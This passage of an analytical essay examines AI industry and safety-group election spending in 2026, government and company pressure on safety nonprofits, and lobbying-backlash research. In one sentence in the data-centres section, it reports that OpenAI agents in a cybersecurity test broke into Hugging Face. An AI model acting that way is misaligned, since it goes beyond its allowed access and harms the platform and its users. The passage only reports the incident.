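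Both sides can defend their spending as a message to other politicians. Kovacevich describes Public First's spending as a promise to support legislators who lead the push for regulation. After the New York race, a state legislator who sponsored a safety bill could expect a lot of help as well as attacks. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat", according to The Information, but hoped it would galvanise support for Public First's agenda.

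It is hard to measure how many legislators either message reached, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. At least some candidates were not intimidated. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, who lost.

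### Safe seats and competitive races

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much safe seats can inflate a super PAC's success rate. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of 18 competitive races. The AI groups' results are therefore more informative when safe seats are excluded.

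| Group | Main results outside safe seats, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | lost with Republicans in the South Carolina Senate race, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st; won with a Democrat in Florida's 25th |
| Public First | won with Democrats in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California; lost with four House Republicans; won with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska |
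| Tomorrow Together | all six of its Republican targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | all five of its targets lost, four Republicans and one Democrat |

Leading the Future's candidate in Florida, Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican supported by Public First. Gage omits this win in saying that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Guardrails and Tomorrow Together have a combined record of 11 for 11, but they had ten different targets because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

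Democrats won control of Congress, gaining more than 40 House seats. The Republican lost in 17 of the 20 races in the table, regardless of which AI group was helping or attacking. Someone could have predicted nearly all of these results from the candidates' parties alone.

The parties' own super PACs are a useful comparison because they also concentrate on close races. According to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), the main Senate Republican super PAC spent only 3% of its money on the winning side, and its House counterpart spent 4%. The Democratic equivalents spent 100% and 91%. If each of Tomorrow Together's six targets had a 95% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all six would have lost about three times in four. Results are correlated in a wave election, so a perfect record was even more likely.

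Fairshake's results also make it harder to blame Leading the Future's losses on voters' dislike of AI. Few voters care about cryptocurrency, yet Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. The crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won. Both networks could have lost simply because they supported Republicans in a bad year for the party.

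The swing between the parties can't explain two results. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a safely Democratic seat in San Francisco. Public First had given another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him, though he was already well known there. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, lost after Guardrails campaigned against him. His race is the strongest example of one that the groups' money may have affected, although his defeat could have had many causes.

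In response, BOLD PAC, the Hispanic Caucus group that had answered Bankman-Fried's spending in Oregon, publicly defended Gomez's record on AI. According to Curi, some Democrats warned that Guardrails' strategy could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

### Data centres and the summer's incidents

The industry's clearest defeat came in local ballot measures on data centres, the large computing facilities that AI requires. Voters in ten states decided 41 of these measures and went against the industry in 40. Candidates also campaigned on the issue. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her, although two of Leading the Future's committees had supported Graham with $4.8 million. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Ohio, Kansas and Iowa, so Graham might well have lost without the nickname.

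In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that higher shares said the same of other factors, including corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026). Voters can call many issues major, so the result is consistent with the Blue Rose survey a few months earlier, in which AI ranked low. Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, even though their organisation campaigns for AI safety and would have gained from a stronger claim.

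Safety philanthropists did little to cause the anger over data centres, which Curi describes as local opposition in both Democratic and Republican districts. People can object to a large facility near their homes without thinking that AI might cause a catastrophe. The industry still faced these residents and safety advocates at the same time, and a candidate who accepted its money risked offending both groups.

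Several serious AI incidents over the summer may also have affected voters. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Hashim and Irwin think these incidents and the reaction to them made the industry's position on preemption untenable.

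However, the incidents can't explain most of the counter-spending. Rogelberg reports that pro-safety committees had already spent nearly $28 million by 26 June, about 63% of their spending through the election. The Bores race was also over by then. The incidents probably mattered more for the autumn campaign, when Guardrails and Tomorrow Together were raising money and Leading the Future was being cautious.

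### The objections from OpenAI staff

Leading the Future also lost money because of people inside the industry. Around the start of October, it became public that Greg Brockman had decided to withhold the second $25 million he and his wife had pledged. Curi attributes the decision partly to an "internal revolt" at OpenAI. Brockman had told staff about the decision in June, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack was not the reason.

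The sum was three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. OpenAI's researchers are hard to replace, which gave them influence over the company's president that an outside group would have had to pay for. Some, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, also donated in support of candidates who favour regulation, according to Curi. Pressure on individual members had earlier helped weaken the Global Climate Coalition. In both cases, pressure cost much less than matching the industry's budget would have.

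Hashim and Irwin say in Transformer that the outlet's own reporting had reportedly helped fuel the staff's objections. If that reporting influenced Brockman, a small amount of philanthropic funding for the outlet may have removed more industry money than Public First spent in New York. Transformer has an interest in that conclusion, and Brockman may have had other reasons.

The withdrawal probably had little effect on the 2026 results. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September, but it still finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so it could have bought far more advertising. The missing $25 million and the example Brockman set for other donors would matter more in 2028.

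### What the spending totals count

Published totals for AI spending on the federal elections differ by several million dollars.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3m | independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs in Transformer's tracker, as of 6 November |
| $79m | spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats in White's tracker |
| $48m | spending by safety groups and individual donors only, as of mid-October |

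The first two totals rely on FEC records, but the trackers appear to include different committees. Gage cites White's work rather than Transformer's for the roughly $2 million listed for Alliance for a Better Future, which suggests only White's total includes it. Transformer's tracker also lists $3.2 million of support for Graham, compared with $4.8 million in press reports. These two differences would explain about half of the gap. The $48 million includes researchers' personal donations, so it can't be compared directly with the $44.4 million that Gage gives for pro-safety super PACs.

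White's tracker, *Tech Influence Watch*, is the source of the $79 million figure. White also publishes contributions and cash on hand there, and warns against adding them to spending because they are the same money at different stages. White criticizes both the AI and cryptocurrency industries and publishes independently with readers' support. Transformer's indirect funding from safety philanthropy is a stronger conflict of interest. In either case, bias is more likely to affect which committees a tracker includes and how it labels them than the amounts, which anyone can check.

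The two election totals predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December. Those reports should change the spending figures only slightly, because super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two as an election approaches. The reports will add more information about who gave money in the last weeks of the campaign.

Neither total covers state elections, where Meta concentrated its $65 million, or most of the work of nonprofits such as Build American AI. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million. Subtracting the industry side's $27.9 million of election spending and the $20 million left over leaves about $27 million unaccounted for, which presumably went to staff, consultants, state committees and other costs. Sledge found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations,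 and some of that money may have paid for the advertising already counted. Bot Mutiny reports that a watchdog group says this routing breaks disclosure rules.

### What each side says it achieved

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." The results support the weaker claim that safety donors could match the industry's spending, which may reassure legislators. But most of their Republican candidates lost, which is a problem for a group that wants support from both parties.

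Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Before the election, it argued that AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, including Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin see its support for Moran as a sign that the network had strayed from its purpose. The support could also have been an attempt to gain influence with a legislator who disagreed with it.

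Others on the industry's side were less optimistic. In October, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Guardrails measures success differently. It wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi before the vote that the test was whether candidates who took the money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would see the money as a central reason. The wave makes it hard to show that the money was a central reason, but politicians may believe it anyway, as they did after Fairshake's victories in 2024.

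## Government and company pressure on AI safety groups, 2024–2026

Most of the industry's election money was meant to influence legislators. Some opponents of AI safety have also targeted advocates directly, with subpoenas, requests for investigations and public accusations. These tactics take little effort for a senator or a large company, but a nonprofit with three employees may lose weeks responding to them. Almost none of this pressure appears in the spending totals for the 2026 elections, so those totals understate the opposition.

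### Cruz's request for a foreign-agent inquiry

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz questioned federal agencies and RAND about Open Philanthropy's money. Then, in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November, he said that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit based in Britain, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The act requires anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register with the Justice Department and disclose the work and the payments.

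Cruz listed several activities as evidence. GovAI was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco that week with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It had sent comments to federal agencies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and its staff had lobbied in Washington. Draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. The act exempts academic work, but Cruz argued that a group loses the exemption once it advocates policies.

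The act defines political activity broadly enough to cover much of this. It is less clear whom Cruz was alleging GovAI worked for. He mentioned research collaborations with the British institute but gave no example of the British government directing GovAI's work. He may have meant that GovAI's small American branch was acting for its British parent, which is a more plausible reading of the law but a much less alarming accusation.

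The letter probably did GovAI little direct harm. Cruz asked for three sets of documents by 12 December, all from the Justice Department. GovAI told Reuters that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). Quick enforcement was unlikely because Cruz's party was in the minority in the Senate and Garland had two months left in office. The greater danger was that officials would become reluctant to meet GovAI's staff or cite their research, which would be hard for outsiders to observe.

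Cruz wrote mostly about the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and US agreements with European governments, which he feared would lead to censorship and help China. He did not mention GovAI's donors in the letter. He seems to have been responding to policies he saw as a threat, and using GovAI as a convenient example of foreign involvement.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

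OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 were more burdensome because the nonprofits themselves had to respond. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. As part of its defence, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported what several of them received.

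| Recipient | What OpenAI wanted | Known cost or response |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston | every funder, with dates and amounts; documents on OpenAI's governance | hired a lawyer; insurers refused to cover the group |
| Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | documents on the California safety bill SB 53 and its effect on OpenAI | free legal help worth thousands or tens of thousands of dollars |
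| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | documents on SB 1047 and on a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion | not reported |
| San Francisco Foundation | any relationship with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Meta; everything it had on OpenAI's structure | called the request "a fishing expedition" |

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. If its lawyer charged $500 an hour, 150 hours of work would have used up that income. Complying could also have exposed former OpenAI employees who had spoken confidentially with the group. Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to produce everything, and he avoided handing over the full set of documents, at least at first.

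The difficulty of getting insurance may have been more serious than the legal bill. Every insurer Johnston approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Futurism attributes the refusals to news coverage of the subpoena. The same publicity brought the nonprofits sympathy.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also called using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena standard procedure. Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit opposing OpenAI's restructuring, so some questions for it were reasonable. But OpenAI didn't need a list of every other donor to find out whether Musk had given money, let alone Encode's correspondence about a state bill. The San Francisco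 Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

In August a judge said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow part of OpenAI's inquiry, "having seen the scope" of what the company was seeking. Later that month a magistrate judge blocked further demands for information about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta had in it, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. OpenAI nonetheless served a subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on 2 October.

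There is little sign that the subpoenas changed policy. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 while Encode was still dealing with its subpoena. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin explains that he had kept quiet until then to avoid distracting from the bill. When he spoke out, some OpenAI employees criticised the company, including Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team. The subpoenas may have deterred other small groups from criticising OpenAI, but nobody has counted such groups.

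OpenAI seems to have been motivated more by the restructuring and the lawsuit than by safety advocacy. The San Francisco Foundation isn't an AI safety group, but OpenAI pursued it because the foundation had asked the state to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The questions about SB 53 and SB 1047 suggest that OpenAI also wanted to learn how its opponents lobbied. The recipients' budgets were tiny, so OpenAI was not reacting to how much they spent.

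### Accusations and official inquiries

In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would benefit the company. Critics of Open Philanthropy had made much the same charge in 2023. Anthropic's support for AI laws could be both sincere and self-interested, and Sacks's accusation doesn't help determine the balance between the two.

Anthropic stayed in politics after the accusation, later giving $40 million to Public First Action. The accusation may have hurt independent nonprofits more. A legislator who believes that warnings about AI are Anthropic's marketing will be harder to persuade, even for a group that has never taken the company's money.

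In the summer of 2026, members of Congress began asking who was funding opposition to AI, mainly opposition to data centres. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign" against data centres (The Washington Times, 2026). On 21 July, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups involved in AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) relies heavily on Bitcoin Policy Institute reports about Chinese and Russian state media and the network of Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China.

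The letter names no AI safety group. Its signers ask whether any organisation that campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent, a question that could in principle cover some safety groups. Several think tanks with safety funding support restrictions on chip exports to China, so there is little reason to suspect them of acting under Chinese influence. One of the signers, Nathaniel Moran, also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The letter is not an attack on safety philanthropy, although a broad investigation could still take up safety groups' time.

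The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, went further by including a safety group in an investigation. On 30 September it confirmed it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organisations over risks to consumers. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency planned to request information from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as "a prominent safety watchdog".

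Officials gave slightly different accounts of when the investigation began. An FTC spokesperson said it began in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that it had begun "a few weeks ago", but also that it had begun before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. If the investigation began before September, the political fight that month can't have caused it. But the fight could still have led the FTC to include METR, because the agency had not yet sent its demands.

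On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It adds that similar demands to outside AI organisations were to follow. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was presenting to investors, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

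Safety advocates might welcome much of this, because they have long wanted the government to examine what AI companies do when their systems cause harm. METR's position is more awkward, because evaluators learn about incidents through confidential access to companies. A demand for its records would take up staff time, and companies might share less with METR if they expected the government to obtain the information.

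### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His posts about the resignation had 173 million views by 25 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry needed ways to control the speed of AI development. Many lawmakers called for regulation.

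The Trump administration responded within a week. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, described EA-linked organisations as a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

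Trump administration officials who attacked effective altruism said that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Effective altruism was also an easy target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members placed themselves on the left, and their average age was 32. Attacking the movement also allowed officials to avoid arguing with Coxon, Amodei and Altman about whether AI was dangerous.

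Johnston (2026), whose Midas Project had been subpoenaed by OpenAI, tried to find out who was behind the wider online campaign. For his Model Republic article *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that criticised safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had existed for some time, but their use rose sharply just after the resignation.

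Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or amplified much of the material. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and two other groups that oppose AI regulation (Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future). Johnston calls Innovation Council Action an industry-affiliated advocacy group and says the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, has ties to it. He also found many posts from people with no known industry connection, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams.

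The Midas Project publishes Model Republic and campaigns for AI safety, so it has an interest in showing that its critics work for the industry. A more basic limitation is that Johnston searched for accounts already promoting these attacks and then looked at who ran them. This method can show that industry-linked accounts took part, but not what share of all criticism came from them. He also had no comparable count for the safety side, where many people were posting about the same events in the same week.

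The pattern of posts also cannot show that anyone was coordinating or paying the critics. People who sincerely dislike AI regulation would also have posted more after a resignation led lawmakers to demand it. An investor in AI companies may post without instructions, and a paid influencer's posts can look much like a volunteer's. Bank records, contracts or testimony from the people involved would be much better evidence. Without them, claims from either side about paid posting are hard to check.

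The timing is better evidence of the cause. Safety donors can't have increased their spending much in the few days between the resignation and the attacks. Public attention and the likelihood of regulation did change. Critics wrote about the donors' earlier grants, but those grants don't explain why so many people started writing about them that week.

### The critics' case

The critics' strongest argument is about shared funding and doesn't require a conspiracy. A few funders support many of the organisations that warn about AI, study its risks, evaluate models and train journalists to report on them. A legislator who hears the same concern from a think tank, an evaluator and a reporter may think that three people reached it independently, when all three may depend on the same foundation. Johnston himself accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread a message about AI risk and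 that they deserve scepticism.

In a post on X on 14 September, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation on financial grounds. He said that Good Ventures held Anthropic shares worth over $7.7 billion, about 15 times their value in early 2025, and that these made up most of its portfolio. He argued that METR could not evaluate Anthropic independently, because the foundation funded METR's wider network and would lose a large sum if Anthropic failed. He also objected that the same money supported the Tarbell Center, which places articles about AI risk in large publications.

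If Bass's figure is right, selling a tenth of the shares would raise about $770 million, roughly three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. Moskovitz therefore did not remove the conflict of interest by transferring his stake to charity. A safety organisation that depends on this money should say so prominently when it publishes anything about Anthropic.

Bass goes too far when he says that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", because the connection he describes, a foundation that owns shares, is much weaker than a salary. His theory is also hard to test, because he counts METR's praise of Anthropic as protecting the shares and its warnings that AI is dangerous as publicity for Anthropic's products. A better test would be to compare METR's reports on Anthropic with its reports on competitors, or with the findings of evaluators who have different funders.

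Some people on the left also think the safety movement is too close to the companies, but for a different reason. Jim Stewartson, for example, dismisses fears about AI as industry hype. On this view, talk of extinction makes the products seem powerful. Many left-wing critics want more regulation, so safety groups that lose their trust could also be losing allies.

Critics within AI safety complain that people who believe the technology may be catastrophic are helping to build it. Coxon's resignation was partly a criticism of this kind. In October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio made a broader appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Safety researchers who stay at the companies can reply that they learn things outsiders can't and may be able to stop a dangerous decision. They also have salaries, shares and friends at the companies, so outsiders have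 reason to be cautious about that reply.

These disagreements are hard to reconcile with a single coordinated campaign. OpenAI demanded private documents from Encode and the Midas Project a year before critics accused safety advocates of trying to entrench OpenAI. The concern about Anthropic is more plausible, given its donations to Public First and the foundation's shares.

### Polls and the White House Accord

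Johnston thought the attacks were working in many ways, mainly because politicians and the White House had adopted them. Forlini thought the attacks might be backfiring, because public hostility to AI seemed to have grown since they began. Both could be right, since Johnston was looking at politicians and Forlini at the public.

Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Showing a change in opinion would require asking the same question before the resignation, again before 14 September, and after the attacks. The closest thing to a comparison over time is polling by Blue Rose Research, which, according to Johnston, suggested that the issue's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. That polling measures how much people care about AI, and people can care more whether they share the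 fears or think them exaggerated.

Blue Rose's earlier ranking of issues and the November exit poll don't fill the gap, because they asked different questions.

Even a reliable rise in concern would not show that the attacks had failed, because the resignation, the warnings from company leaders and weeks of news coverage were also raising concern. Suppose 50% of people were worried about AI at the start of September, and the news alone would have raised this to 65%. If the attacks persuaded 5% of people not to worry, a later poll would find 60%, which is still a rise of ten points.

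If Democrats became much more worried and Republicans slightly less, average concern would rise, but a law that needed votes from both parties would become harder to pass. Forlini reports that some people feared the attacks would destroy the common ground starting to form on AI rules. That fear is worth taking seriously because Republican voters became much more sceptical about climate change after 2007, as conservative media attacked Gore.

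The attacks also targeted particular people and organisations. Someone can worry about AI and still distrust effective altruists, and a poll about extinction doesn't measure that distrust. It would be more useful to ask whether people trust METR's findings, or whether congressional offices have stopped meeting with safety groups. If officials no longer believed advocates, the advocates' money would achieve less even if the public agreed with them.

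The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is equally ambiguous evidence of whether the attacks worked. On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump hosted Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose donations had helped start Leading the Future. They signed voluntary safety commitments, and Trump backed self-regulation by the industry, according to Constantin. The accord suggests that the attacks had not convinced the government that AI posed no serious risk, but if their purpose was to prevent binding laws, a voluntary agreement was close to what the industry wanted.

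The accord has since become more demanding. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Safety groups had argued for such outside scrutiny, and it was included despite the attacks on METR. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the agreement does not require them to choose a safety nonprofit.

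## What experiments and lobbying studies say about backlash

Nobody can rerun the Waxman–Markey fight or the 2026 elections without the donors' money, so any judgment about what the advocates provoked depends on imperfect comparisons. Researchers who study lobbying and public opinion can sometimes make better comparisons, either by following many policy issues at once or by randomly assigning some people to read about a political event. Their studies help separate four possible causes of a reaction: an advocate's presence, its tactics, the source of its money and the cost of the policy it wants. Most of these researchers weren't studying philanthropists, so it's unclear how much each result applies to grants.

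### Whether lobbying provokes more lobbying

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) argued in *Counteractive Lobbying* that groups sometimes do this to cancel out lobbying by the other side. If this is common, lobbying a legislator prompts opponents to lobby the same legislator, and a donor who pays for lobbying should expect to lose part of the benefit.

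Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that the theory explains most lobbying. In Austen-Smith and Wright's formal model, lobbying a legislator is worthwhile only if it might change the legislator's position, so both sides should concentrate on legislators who are undecided or nearly so. A group should lobby its weak allies less than undecided legislators and no more than its weak opponents, and it should not lobby its firmest allies at all. But research by Frank Baumgartner, Beth Leech and others found that lobbyists concentrate on their allies, avoid their opponents and seldom approach the undecided.

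Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is a kind of subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than their staff can handle, and lobbyists give sympathetic offices free research, political intelligence and labour. This can work without changing anyone's mind. The Horizon fellowships are a good example. On this view, a lobbyist's visit to an ally is weak evidence that the other side provoked the visit. Opponents may still react once a subsidised legislator produces a serious bill, but they would be reacting to a policy threat.

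The evidence for counteractive lobbying is stronger in the courts. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Solowiej and Collins, 2009) studied amicus briefs, which are written arguments from groups that are not parties to a case, in cases from 1953 to 2001. It found strong support for the idea that groups file briefs to neutralise their opponents' briefs. It is hard to tell how much groups were reacting to each other, because a case that matters a lot to one side usually matters to the other too. A brief is also much cheaper than a national lobbying campaign, so groups can probably answer each other more readily in court than in Congress.

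### What happened to 98 issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides the broadest evidence on when opponents appear. Studies of lobbying often start with a famous fight, so both sides are certain to have taken part. To avoid this, the researchers drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had most recently dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what one health programme paid social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and tracked each issue for about four years.

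On 25 of the 98 issues, nobody organised to defend the existing policy, usually because the push for change was too weak to threaten anyone and Congress moves slowly enough that opponents can wait. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a lack of opposition was a good predictor of failure. For example, the Pentagon's plan to upgrade its Chinook helicopters had no active opponents but got no money during the study. Sam Bankman-Fried's request for $30 billion of pandemic funding seems to have failed in much the same way.

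This fits the idea of an entry threshold. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest something similar, writing that people may defend the status quo only when a challenge to it passes "some threshold of likely success". They think groups decide how much to commit based on both a proposal's chances and how far their rivals have mobilised. A donor would like to know which matters more, because only the second gives a reason to keep a campaign small while its bill is advancing. It isn't possible to tell from the 98 issues, because proposals with good prospects also tend to have many active supporters.

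The study is better known for finding that the side with more resources got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. Under the simple contest formula, a side with twice its opponents' budget should win two-thirds of the time. Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other computer companies, for example, lobbied together to loosen export controls on fast computers, but failed because senators on the Armed Services Committee didn't want to look soft on defence.

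Opponents' money could still do harm. Most of the resource measures cover everything an organisation had, such as its sales, staff or members, and a large company may put very little of that into one issue. Rich and poor groups also often worked on the same side, which weakens any link between a group's wealth and its success. And if each side raises its effort when the other does, large budgets will tend to oppose each other, and the results will look random even if every dollar affects the outcome. This matching of effort would also lower a donor's return. Meng and Rode's estimate that corporate lobbying cut Waxman–Markey's chances suggests that money can matter on a particular bill.

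Defending the policy already in place was one of the best single predictors of winning. Of each side's resources, only support from government officials had a statistically significant link to success, and the link was most consistent for mid-level allies such as committee chairs and senior officials in federal departments. This fits the advice of Carol Greenough, the Oregon organiser who told effective altruists to spend time with committee chairs. The finding doesn't prove that chairs cause success, because a chair may prefer to join a side that is already winning.

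Egerod and Junk (2022), in *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process*, tried to measure how much one side's strength hurts the other's chance of success. They studied 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one camp. A 25% increase in a camp's relative size was associated with a rise of 16 percentage points in its chance of success and a fall of about 9.5 points in its opponents' chance. Camps with more types of group also did better.

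Part of that fall in the opponents' chance comes from how the study counts success, because when one camp wins an issue the other loses it. The numbers also don't show whether a stronger camp causes new opponents to appear, only how much it hurts the existing ones. Egerod and Junk expect the harm to be largest where the other camp can't respond quickly, for instance because it has run out of money or can't easily recruit new kinds of ally. Most small nonprofits are in that position, but the AI companies are not. An advantage that safety donors buy over the industry will therefore probably not last as long as one the industry buys over them.

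### How the public reacts to a visible victory

Lobbying data leave out voters, who may also turn against a movement. Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, many commentators advised the Court to go slowly in case a victory for gay rights enraged the public. Donors now hear similar advice to keep a low profile. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested whether the public reacts this way. They counted as backlash only a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo, rather than any adverse reaction.

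In the experiment, 2,402 people recruited online each received one of four invented news stories at random. In one, an Oregon court legalised same-sex marriage, and in another, the state legislature did. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. Participants then answered questions about how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

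The researchers found no backlash in the whole sample. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports that there was also none among evangelical Christians or people who strongly favour social hierarchy, the groups the researchers thought most likely to react. They repeated the survey on a new sample in June 2013, in the days after the Supreme Court issued two real rulings in favour of same-sex marriage, and again found no change in opinion.

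If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly 600 people read each story. That is probably enough to detect a shift of about eight points on a yes-or-no question, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift of two or three points, which is sometimes enough to decide an election. A survey taken straight after a ruling also can't detect a reaction that builds over months. The results are good evidence against an immediate surge of public anger, but weaker evidence against a small or delayed one.

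The parade story comes closest of the three to testing whether an advocate's presence alone provokes people, since a parade changes no law. The result is mildly reassuring for a donor. But same-sex marriage costs its opponents no money, whereas a carbon price does, and none of the stories mentioned who had paid for the campaign. Most Americans had also been hearing about gay rights for decades, while opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to change in either direction.

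In *Elite Mobilization* (2020) and the book *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2024), Bishin and colleagues argue that anti-gay leaders drove the conflict over gay rights by inciting opposition that observers then mistook for a spontaneous public reaction. The book re-examines what many people consider the textbook case of backlash, the 2010 Iowa election in which voters removed three judges who had helped to legalise same-sex marriage.

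Organised groups also defeated the Kyoto treaty while most of the public favoured it. The attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 also began with officials, investors and commentators. If this pattern is common, a donor who polls the public after a campaign and finds no change may still have provoked serious opposition. The donor would do better to watch what trade associations, party leaders and friendly media do. Public opinion could follow them later.

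### Protest tactics

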